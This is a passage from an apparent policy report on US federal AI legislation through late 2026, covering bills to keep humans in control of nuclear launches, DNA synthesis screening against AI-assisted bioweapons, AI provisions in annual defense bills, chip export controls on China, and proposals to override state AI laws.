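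Trahan's party will control the House in January. In November 2026 the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, joined the call for liability rules in a published plan, according to Lau and colleagues. The plan also called for mandatory incident reports and government power to halt the deployment of models that posed a catastrophic risk, the kind of harm that lawsuits are least adequate to address.

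## Bills on nuclear launch and on AI-assisted biological weapons

Legal damages can't undo a nuclear war and would do little for the victims of an engineered epidemic, so some bills try to block one route to catastrophe without regulating frontier models. The nuclear bills would require that a human make any decision to launch. The biological bills would have the government study how AI might help people make weapons, or require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

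### A ban on paying for an AI launch

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, announced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023 in April 2023 with Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican. The bill would bar federal spending on using an autonomous weapons system without "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch.

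The bill defines an autonomous weapons system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It defines meaningful human control as human control over the choice of targets and the time, location and manner of use. An officer who only switched the system on would not be exercising meaningful human control.

The bill uses the definition of an autonomous weapons system in the version of Pentagon Directive 3000.09 in force on the day of enactment. In June 2026 President Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, as Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If the bill had become law, the rewrite could not have narrowed the ban.

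The bill would have changed little at first, because the Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 nuclear review to keep a human "in the loop". It was meant to guard against "any future change in policy", according to Markey's press release, which Framingham Source reprinted.

A spending ban has some force because officials who knowingly violate it can lose their jobs or face prosecution, and the Pentagon's lawyers review weapons long before anyone uses them. But read literally, the bill covers only the use of such a system, so the Pentagon could still have built and tested one.

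The bill also does not cover AI that only gives advice. Suppose an AI warning system mistakes a sensor fault for a Russian attack, and the president orders a launch in response. This would not break the ban, because people chose the targets and the time. Mistaken advice may be the more likely way for AI to start a nuclear war, since a president would have only minutes to decide and little chance to check the warning.

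AIP's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) lists 25 House cosponsors, five of them Republicans. Markey's three Senate cosponsors were Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders, none of them Republicans. The House sent its version to the Armed Services and Foreign Affairs committees, and LegiScan's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023) shows no later action. Markey also drafted an amendment to the annual defense bill based on his proposal, according to Fox News, but Congress did not enact it.

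The Future of Life Institute campaigned on the same danger. In July 2023 it released *Artificial Escalation*, a short film in which military AI helps push the United States and China toward nuclear war. It is unclear whether the institute helped draft or promote Markey's bill.

### The policy statement that became law

Markey tried again in July 2024 with a much weaker amendment to the defense bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2024). It would have set a national policy that a person take part in every step critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" would have extended the policy to the warnings and advice that the 2023 bill left out, but the amendment had no spending ban and no definition of control. The Senate never took it up.

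In December 2024 Congress enacted a different statement as section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). According to the copy in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" to use nuclear weapons. Congress also stated in the section that AI could improve early warning networks and military planning.

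| | Launch bill, 2023 | Markey amendment, 2024 | Section 1638, enacted 2024 | Senate committee text, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Spending ban | Policy statement | Policy statement | Prohibition |
| Launch | Requires meaningful human control | Human in the loop | Principle of positive human action | AI may not make the decision |
| Choice of targets | Requires meaningful human control | Human in the loop if critical to the president's decision | Not mentioned | No ban |
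| Warnings and advice to the president | Not covered | Human in the loop if critical | No human required | Outside the launch ban |
| Furthest point reached | Referral | Filed | Law | Committee approval |

Suppose the Pentagon built a system that the president could switch on in a crisis, and that would choose targets and launch missiles by itself if it lost contact with every senior commander. The 2023 bill would have barred the government from spending money to use it, because no person would control the targets or the timing. Under section 1638, government lawyers could argue that switching the system on was the required human action. Even if they were wrong, the section sets no penalty, and it's doubtful that anyone could enforce it in court.

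Unlike the 2023 bill, Section 1638 covers the danger of forged launch orders. It mentions the validation of communications from commanders, so using AI in a way that made a forged order easier to pass off as real would be contrary to policy.

In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, Encode says it helped develop "key aspects" of the section and led a coalition that included former defense officials and arms control experts. It also credits Markey, Lieu and Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat. The Future of Life Institute has given Encode money, but the announcement does not mention it or name the coalition's members.

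Encode is right that section 1638 was a first, but its announcement overstates the section's strength by describing it as "ensuring" that final authorization stays under human control. *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, the Center for AI Policy's review of the defense bill, also overstates it, describing the section as directing that nuclear weapons remain under "meaningful human control". That phrase comes from the 2023 bill, and Congress left it out of section 1638.

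Congress did at least put into law the principle that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The next administration might otherwise have dropped that principle quietly. It had little opposition: Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to it in November 2024. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) noted that the measure matched their agreement.

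### The launch ban returns in 2026

A dispute over military AI revived the idea of a binding ban. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to Liang, the Pentagon then took coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to remove contract terms against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Under such a policy, it matters a great deal which uses the law forbids, and a statement that AI "should not" compromise safeguards probably doesn't make any use unlawful.

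Several Democratic senators proposed firmer rules. Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March, would ban the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, according to *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026), a release from her office. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would also ban the use of AI to target them, her office said in *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026). Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* went furthest in limiting AI's role in advising the president, as it would forbid any use of AI that removed people from actions critical to informing the president's decisions.

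On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a defense bill that would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The wording came largely from a bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons, both Democrats, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The wording does not ban AI targeting. The House committee's version would only require the Pentagon to update its directive, leaving the department more discretion.

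MeriTalk reported that the full House passed its bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. In mid-November, the two chambers still had to negotiate a final version, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The final text was not public on 4 December, so it was unclear whether it included the launch ban.

### Two bills on AI and biosecurity

In July 2023, Markey and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, introduced two bills on AI and biological weapons. The Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act would have required the health department's emergency preparedness office to study whether AI could help someone create dangerous pathogens or chemical weapons. The study would have covered models with public weights and specialized tools for designing biological molecules. The second bill, the Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and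 Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats Act, would have required the department to plan for such threats.

Neither bill would have restricted AI developers or required anyone to test a model before release. Both senators sat on the health committee, which was then working on a renewal of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, the main law on the federal response to health emergencies. The renewal was the obvious legislation to attach their bills to. The committee approved it in July 2023, but the full Senate never voted on it, and parts of the existing law expired that September.

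Congressional leaders put a renewal into the December 2024 spending package, then cut it when Trump and Elon Musk attacked the package. Markey and Budd's bills expired when that Congress ended. Their content had little to do with it, since the much larger renewal that might have included them failed too.

### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who gets a virus design from an AI model still has to make the virus. One way is to order the DNA from a company that builds it to specification, and screening gives the company a chance to stop the order:

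1. The company checks the customer. It confirms who the buyer is and whether they have a plausible reason to want the material.
2. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins.
3. If the software finds a match, the company investigates. It then fills the order, or refuses it and reports the buyer.

A match is often innocent, because vaccine researchers need parts of dangerous viruses too, so the software can't replace the customer check.

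Under a 2024 federal framework, companies would have had to screen sequences of at least 200 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), with the minimum falling to 50 in October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A lower minimum makes it harder to avoid screening by ordering a long sequence in pieces.

AI weakens the second step, because a newly designed sequence might be dangerous without closely resembling anything in a database. Under the 2024 framework, companies would eventually have had to look for sequences known to make an organism harmful, even if they didn't come from a listed pathogen. That would have helped, but software can't detect a harmful function that scientists don't yet understand.

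Screening began as an industry practice. Scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and companies started to screen voluntarily a few years later, as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) recount in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. The government first issued guidance in 2010.

#### The bills and their backers

In July 2023, Markey and Representative Anna Eshoo introduced the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, which would have made gene synthesis screening mandatory. The bill expired when that Congress ended. The Nucleic Acid Screening Act of 2024, which the Center for AI Policy endorsed, did not become law either.

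Tom Cotton, the sponsor of the Chip Security Act, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) with Amy Klobuchar on 29 January 2026. The bill would direct the Commerce Secretary to require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*).

Senator Cotton's office listed endorsements from several companies the bill would affect, including Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks. These companies have a commercial reason to want a law, because companies that screen bear costs that less careful competitors avoid. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) praised the bill for setting standards that many leading firms already meet.

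Americans for Responsible Innovation argued for the bill on safety grounds in a two-page brief, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026). The brief estimates that about 100,000 people worldwide could engineer a pandemic virus and warns that AI could increase that number dramatically. The estimate is hard to verify, and very few of those people would want to start a pandemic. But the argument for screening doesn't depend on the exact number, since one capable person could be enough to start one.

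In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. This was easy for them to support because DNA companies would bear most of the cost.

Under S. 3741, the company from earlier sections could release its model unchanged, even though the model might help someone make a dangerous virus. A user who followed the model's advice would still have to get an order past a DNA supplier. This protection works whichever model gave the advice, including a Chinese model or one with public weights. It would not stop someone who stole a live sample from a laboratory.

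#### The White House policy of November 2026

The executive branch acted before Congress did. In May 2025, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the 2024 framework within 90 days. The new policy appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The nonprofit, which works on nuclear and biological threats, thinks the policy is well designed but too narrow.

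Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with NIST-verified software. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory will have to block jobs that such software has not authorized. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

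The requirement to use a certified supplier does not cover privately funded buyers, who do an estimated 25 percent of research on human pathogens in the United States. A university laboratory with a federal grant must comply, while a startup with private investors can order the same genetic sequence from a company that does not screen orders. If 95 of 100 suppliers screened their orders, they would stop fewer than 95 percent of attackers, because a determined attacker would look for the other five.

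A federal law could close this gap for sales within the United States, but foreign suppliers are harder to reach. China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) argues that suppliers abroad might adopt American rules to keep selling to American customers. This is plausible for large exporters but less so for a small company that sells only in its own country.

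By 12 November 2026 Congress had not enacted S. 3741 or H.R. 10197, a bipartisan House bill on the same subject. ChinaTalk describes a House bill by August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, and Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, as narrower than Cotton's. That bill may be H.R. 10197. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to merge S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 and pass the result early in 2027.

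### Did a narrow scope help?

A narrow scope seems to have helped these bills win supporters. A senator can vote for either kind of bill without taking a view on superintelligence or deciding how to define a frontier model. Republicans on the Armed Services Committee accepted a launch ban in 2026, and DNA companies asked Congress to regulate them. In February 2026 the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* called such screening one of the increasingly rare issues with real bipartisan momentum.

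But supporters gave up little. The launch ban mostly restates a promise the Pentagon had already made, and the DNA companies that endorsed S. 3741 would gain from a rule that bound their competitors. The Senate committee also left out the ban on AI targeting, which would have limited the Pentagon more.

A narrow scope also did not get the measures out of committee as standalone bills. The 2023 launch bill had Republican cosponsors in the House but went no further than referral, and AIP's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action on S. 3741 after its introduction. Markey and Budd's proposals, which called only for a study and a strategy, also failed.

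Section 1638 is the one clear success, but it was also nonbinding and part of the annual defense bill, so its narrow subject doesn't fully explain why it passed. If the final 2027 defense bill includes the binding launch ban, that will be better evidence that a narrow proposal can become law and remain binding.

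## The annual defense bill as a route into law

Kraus (2026) points out in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since OpenAI released ChatGPT has taken place in the annual defense bill, the NDAA. Section 1638, the policy statement on AI and nuclear weapons, became law in the NDAA for fiscal 2025. In early December 2026, the launch ban and the Chip Security Act depended on the bill for fiscal 2027.

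### Why Congress adds unrelated bills

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets military policy and authorizes defense spending. Each act is named for the fiscal year it covers, which begins the previous October, so the fiscal 2026 act became law in December 2025. The Senate Armed Services Committee calls that act the 65th annual NDAA.

Members of Congress attach their bills to the NDAA because few colleagues want to vote against the whole package. The fiscal 2027 bill, for example, includes a pay raise for service members, as Kasanmascheff (2026) notes in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

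Presidents also find the bill hard to reject. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argues that Trump will have to sign "almost anything" in it because he wants more defense spending and money for the Iran war. This slightly overstates the pressure on him, since he vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, partly because it didn't repeal Section 230, and Congress had to override him.

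Some of the additions have nothing to do with the military. The fiscal 2026 act gave federal survivor benefits to the families of firefighters who die of job-related cancers, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025). The drafts for fiscal 2027 would extend the Export-Import Bank and a law on sharing information about cyberattacks, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). But congressional leaders reject many proposals. In 2025 they left out housing measures and an expansion of fertility treatment, according to the Washington Examiner's *NDAA text neglects IVF expansion and housing but includes China restrictions* (2025).

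### How a provision gets into the final text

1. The Armed Services Committee in each chamber writes its own version of the bill, usually in late spring or early summer. A member can ask the chair to include a provision or offer it as an amendment at the markup.
2. Each chamber can then amend its bill on the floor. Senate leaders gather the changes they agree on into a manager's amendment, so that senators can adopt many proposals with one vote.
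3. Leaders of the two Armed Services Committees negotiate a single text. They need the approval of other committees' chairs for provisions that fall under those committees' authority.
4. Each chamber votes on the negotiated text as a whole. Members have almost no chance to change it at this stage.

On 31 July 2025, Senator Mike Rounds introduced *S. 2604*, a bill to create a Pentagon steering committee on artificial general intelligence. The Senate and House defense bills each had a section on the subject. Negotiators combined the two sections, and the result became law on 18 December.

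Support in both chambers does not guarantee that a provision becomes law. The House and Senate versions of the fiscal 2027 bill would both make it easier for the military to repair its own equipment. Mike Rogers, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, doubted that major reforms of this kind would make the final text, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. A different version of the repair reform had failed the year before, according to Field (2026) in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*.

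Several people can remove a provision during the talks. In 2026 the main negotiators were Rogers, Senate chairman Roger Wicker, and the two committees' senior Democrats, Adam Smith and Jack Reed. Party leaders can refuse to schedule a bill that contains something they oppose. Chairs of other committees have influence mainly by custom. Export controls, for example, fall under the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees, and the negotiators rarely want to delay a defense bill over a provision that one of those chairs rejects.

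Negotiators can remove a provision without a recorded vote. The explanatory statement they publish with the final text may mention what they dropped, but often without giving a reason. They meet in private, and Eastland notes that the White House and federal agencies typically lobby for their last changes during these talks. Much of what outsiders know about the talks therefore comes from anonymous participants or from people claiming credit afterward.

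### Fiscal 2024 and 2025: reports on autonomous weapons

In the fiscal 2024 act, Congress required the Pentagon to brief the defense committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2025 act added annual reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes both requirements. The briefing rule doesn't let the committees block changes, but it became more important in June 2026, when Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive.

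The fiscal 2025 act also gave the National Security Agency's AI Security Center a statutory basis, which CAISI still lacked two years later. There is no clear evidence that safety groups sought any of these three provisions. Encode's work on section 1638 is better documented, but most of that documentation comes from Encode itself.

### Fiscal 2026: planning for advanced AI

The fiscal 2026 act had nearly three times as many AI measures as the fiscal 2025 act, according to GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026). Many were meant to help the military adopt AI faster. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) described the act's safeguards as "very limited guardrails."

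#### The steering committee

Section 1535 required the Defense Secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and most of the other members are senior officers and officials.

The committee has to write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including artificial general intelligence (AGI). It must also forecast how such systems could develop, study what rival countries are doing, and consider how people could override a military AI system. Its report is due on 31 January 2027. The Pentagon has to publish the unclassified part, according to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

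Kraus reports that an earlier version of the bill defined AGI as systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks." The final text has no definition, so the committee can decide which systems are close enough to AGI to consider.

The section also provides no staff or budget. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that the committee existed, though the law didn't require the Pentagon to announce it. Even if the committee started on time and met every three months, as the law requires, it might hold only three or four meetings before its report was due. In March, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked for a briefing on the Pentagon's plans. Such requests may matter more than the report, because the committee has nothing further to deliver after the end of January, though it doesn't expire until 31 December 2027.

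#### Assessing and protecting the Pentagon's models

Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework by 1 June 2027 for assessing the AI models it uses, and to assess every major system by 1 January 2028. The framework must cover performance, testing, security and ethical principles. It must also let the Pentagon rely on other agencies' assessments, which could give CAISI's tests some weight in military purchasing.

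The definition of a major system leaves a large gap. It covers only systems that have at least 500 users a year and that the Pentagon has already put to operational use, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025). It would therefore exclude a targeting model with 60 users, though it would probably include a chatbot that 5,000 employees use to handle sensitive personnel records.

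Kraus suspects that the framework will be less cautious than the law's wording. Hegseth's strategy for military AI states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment means getting a system to do what people intend. Congress set no minimum standard for models, so the Pentagon could follow the law and still approve nearly every model.

Section 1513 comes closest to regulating AI developers. It requires a framework to protect the AI systems the Pentagon buys against theft, tampering and disloyal employees. According to Mondaq, the Pentagon must then write the framework into its contracting rules, which will bind companies that develop or host AI for it. A developer can avoid the rules by refusing military work. One that accepts them might improve security for all its models, or it might only isolate a separate version for the government.

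The table shows the main enacted provisions on AI risk, security and planning. A dash means that no safety group is known to have had a part in the provision.

| Fiscal year | Provision | What it requires | Does it bind private developers? | Safety group's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Briefings on Directive 3000.09 | Tell Congress about changes to the policy within 30 days | No | — |
| 2025 | Autonomous weapons reports | Report approvals and deployments every year through 2029 | No | — |
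| 2025 | AI Security Center | Gives the NSA center a legal basis | No | — |
| 2025 | Section 1638 | States a policy of human control over nuclear decisions | No | Encode says it helped develop key parts |
| 2026 | Section 1061 | Tell Congress within 30 days about waivers of Directive 3000.09 | No | — |
| 2026 | Section 1512 | Adopt a Pentagon-wide security policy for AI | No | — |
| 2026 | Section 1513 | Set security standards for AI the Pentagon buys | Yes, through military contracts | ARI says it advocated for the section |
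| 2026 | Section 1533 | Assess major Pentagon AI systems by 2028 | No | ARI says it helped the section survive the talks |
| 2026 | Section 1535 | Plan for advanced AI and report by January 2027 | No | ARI says it helped shape both chambers' versions |
| 2026 | Section 6601 | Write NSA guidance on protecting advanced AI from foreign theft or sabotage | No | — |

The claims about the 2026 sections come from ARI itself and are hard to check because the talks were private. ARI also had allies outside the safety field. *AFPI Priorities in the FY26 NDAA* (2025), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, includes AI model assessment and security rules for purchases.

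Congress was more willing to restrict private companies when China was involved. The fiscal 2026 act included the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, which limits American investment in Chinese AI, chips and high-performance computing. Treasury Department rules already banned some investments in AI systems trained above certain amounts of compute and required notice of others. These compute thresholds were similar to the one in S. 2938. The new law gave the department clear authority to change its rules and authorized $150 million a year for two years.

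### The GAIN AI Act

Banks's GAIN AI Act, the most contested AI proposal in the 2025 talks, would have given American companies priority over buyers in China for advanced AI chips, but it never became law.

The Act's priority for American customers would limit Chinese access only while chips were scarce. Suppose a company can make 100,000 of a certain chip in a quarter, and American customers want 90,000 while Chinese customers want 30,000. Chinese customers could get at most 10,000, and none if American demand rose to 100,000. If the company could make 120,000, it could fill all the original orders, provided the government allowed the sales.

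Senators included the Act in their version of the defense bill, which the Senate passed 77 to 20 in October 2025. Eastland reports that Nvidia then led a campaign, with White House support, to have it removed. Banks later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the Act. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called it "detrimental" to the United States while visiting Congress late that year.

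On 7 December 2025, the negotiators published a final text that left out both the Act and a proposal to override state AI laws. The Act's omission was one of two wins on chips for the White House that month. The other was the administration's agreement to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

At the Senate Banking Committee's hearing a year later, Huang said the highest-end chips should go to American companies. Banks reminded him of Nvidia's campaign against a bill with much the same aim. Huang replied that he did not recall calling the bill detrimental and did not know its details.

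### Fiscal 2027: three bills on chips

The House passed its fiscal 2027 defense bill, H.R. 8800, on 22 July 2026. According to Kasanmascheff, the bill had no export ban comparable to the one senators were proposing. Huizenga had drafted an amendment in June to add the Chip Security Act, but there is no sign that the House adopted the amendment.

According to *Tech* (2026), a press report of 15 July on the website of Senator Jim Banks's office, senators planned to put the AI OVERWATCH Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act into the manager's amendment to the Senate's defense bill, S. 4784. A day earlier, the vote to begin debate had failed because Democrats objected to the Iran war and the bill's cost. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate committee's text, which suggests that the full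 Senate had not passed a version. Even so, the planned amendment showed what senior senators wanted from the talks.

#### What the bills would do

The AI OVERWATCH Act deals with legal sales. As introduced in the House, it would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports to China. Congress could then block the license by joint resolution. The president could veto the resolution, so Congress would usually need two thirds of each chamber to stop a sale the administration wanted.

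The defense bill version adds a stronger measure, a ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern. Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200. In July the ban's length fell from two years to 18 months. Lau and colleagues describe a revised text in November with a permanent ban, while Eastland reported on 3 December that the ban would last at least 18 months. Eastland's account is more recent, but only the final text can settle the ban's length. If Trump signed the bill on 18 December 2026 and the period began that day, an 18-month ban would last until 18 June 2028.

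The ban would allow large sales of older chips. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records cited by Lau and colleagues. All were presumably below the Blackwell level. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China, though it could resume if both governments agreed.

The Act would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centers, which location checks can't prevent. It would go further than the Commerce Department's November rule, which requires licenses for only some such arrangements.

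The MATCH Act targets the machines that make chips. American officials would first negotiate with allies, whose companies include ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. The administration would then have to apply American controls to foreign companies' sales. Negotiators softened a ban on servicing restricted machines already in China, so companies could keep servicing them with American permission. Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance, so a generous licensing policy could keep Chinese factories running for years.

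The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's argument that Huawei can't replace Nvidia depends on China's limited chip production. The MATCH Act would help keep that production limited. It would also cost allies money, since ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Allies would be easier to persuade to cooperate if American companies gave up comparable sales.

Eastland says the Chip Security Act requires "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" that can prevent diversion to countries such as China. An exporter might therefore comply by keeping reliable records of its chips instead of using a timed check, much as under the June version.

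#### From the Nvidia affair to Scott's approval

Congress passes a defense authorization bill every year, so sponsors often try to attach measures that might not pass alone. The GAIN AI Act, which Americans for Responsible Innovation supported, took this route in 2025. It would have required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to US buyers before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of the fiscal 2026 defense bill, which passed in October 2025. Nvidia opposed the measure, and negotiators left it out of the final bill that became law in December.

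Lau and colleagues report that House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions to the final defense bill. Lawmakers circulated revised wording from the three chip bills and from a fourth, the BLADE Act, which was not among those later cleared.

Tim Scott gave the bills the last approval they needed on 3 December, shortly before Huang testified to Scott's committee. Scott had not signaled support for them before that day, according to Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Eastland's sources said the three bills had changed very little during the talks.

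Before the hearing that morning, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, estimated a chance of up to 65 percent that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass. Scott's approval should raise that estimate. But by 4 December the negotiators had published no final text for either chamber to vote on. The whole package, including the chip measures, could fail in the Senate if Democrats' continuing objections to the Iran war or the bill's cost kept it short of 60 votes.

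The nuclear launch ban, Grassley's whistleblower amendment and other AI provisions were also still uncertain. A House Armed Services Committee draft contained a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, but only within the Pentagon.

### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The GAIN AI Act had formally been in a stronger position than the three chip bills of 2026. The full Senate had passed a defense bill containing it, whereas the chip bills were only in a proposed amendment. But the people who could remove a provision had since changed their minds or priorities, and that mattered more than the earlier Senate vote.

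The Nvidia affair explains part of the difference. Johnson's support and Scott's approval came after it, and Nvidia was in a poor position to lobby while its chief executive was out of office. But in July, more than three months before the affair became public, senators had planned to include the same three bills. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved versions of all three, including the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 and the Chip Security Act unanimously.

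The White House also had less reason to fight. It had backed Nvidia against the GAIN AI Act, but Trump had repeatedly said that China shouldn't get Blackwell chips, so a ban on them would put his stated policy into law. Nvidia was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the quarter that ended in October. The November elections may have mattered as well, because Republicans who disliked the bills could expect Democratic chairs to introduce similar or stricter ones in January.

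### The costs of this route

Sponsors lose control of their text once it enters the talks. The steering committee provision lost its definition of AGI, and the MATCH Act lost its ban on servicing machines. But standalone bills get weaker too. The House Foreign Affairs Committee publicly made the largest known changes to the Chip Security Act months before the final negotiations. The greater danger in the NDAA is that a provision is dropped entirely, as the GAIN AI Act was.

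The defense bill's military focus is a bigger limitation for safety groups. Armed Services chairs can easily add rules on how the Pentagon buys or uses AI, because their committees have jurisdiction over it. A duty to test commercial models before release falls mainly under the Commerce committees. In the Senate, it would need the consent of Commerce chair Ted Cruz, who helped keep the federal testing institute out of must-pass bills in 2024. Adding a proposal to the defense bill can spare it the wait for floor time, but a hostile chair can still block it without holding a hearing or explaining a vote.

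The military focus also affects what happens after a provision passes, because Sections 1533 and 1535 both rely on the Pentagon to examine its own conduct, under leaders who have made speed their priority. Basumallik and colleagues recommend that Congress use letters, hearings and regular briefings to make sure the work continues. Members who cared about a provision before it passed will have more reason to do this, but many riders have only a few committed supporters.

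The bill gets the least debate at the end of the process. Negotiators released the fiscal 2026 text on a Sunday night, and the House passed it within the week. The enacted law is 1,259 pages long by Kraus's count, so a member would have had to read about 250 pages a day to finish it in five days. Trump signed it 11 days after the text appeared.

Earlier stages are more open. Rounds published his AGI proposal as a bill four months before the final text, and anyone could read the Foreign Affairs Committee's versions of the chip bills before the talks began. The House passed the fiscal 2026 act 312 to 112, according to Holland & Knight (2025), but a vote on the whole act doesn't show how many members supported a single provision, such as the AGI committee, or knew the act contained it.

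## Federal override of state AI laws and its effect on the safety bills

When negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act from the defense bill in December 2025, they also dropped a proposal to override state AI laws. Many technology companies want such an override, known as preemption, so they can follow one national rule. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, and other states could add different requirements.

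Safety groups want a federal frontier AI law, but they fear that Congress will override state AI laws in exchange for a weak federal one. The main bipartisan House proposals of 2026 offered binding federal duties for developers in exchange for reducing states' power to regulate them.

### Floors, ceilings and moratoriums

Suppose a state requires frontier developers to have an independent safety audit every six months, and Congress then passes a law requiring one every year. If the federal law is a floor, the stricter state rule survives, and developers must still have two audits a year. The federal law would override a state rule that required an audit only every two years.

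If the federal law is a ceiling, states cannot require more than its yearly audit. A moratorium stops states from enforcing their rules for a set time, so developers need no audit during that time unless Congress also passes its own rule.

### From the budget bill to the executive order

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The bill contained no federal safety rules to replace them. Putting the ban in a budget bill was attractive because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, and the ban could not get 60 votes. Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money to satisfy the Senate's rules for budget bills. Senator Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year version with him, then abandoned it.

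On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The margin overstates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal once it was clear he would lose. Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Future of Life Institute had opposed the moratorium, along with child safety advocates and many state attorneys general.

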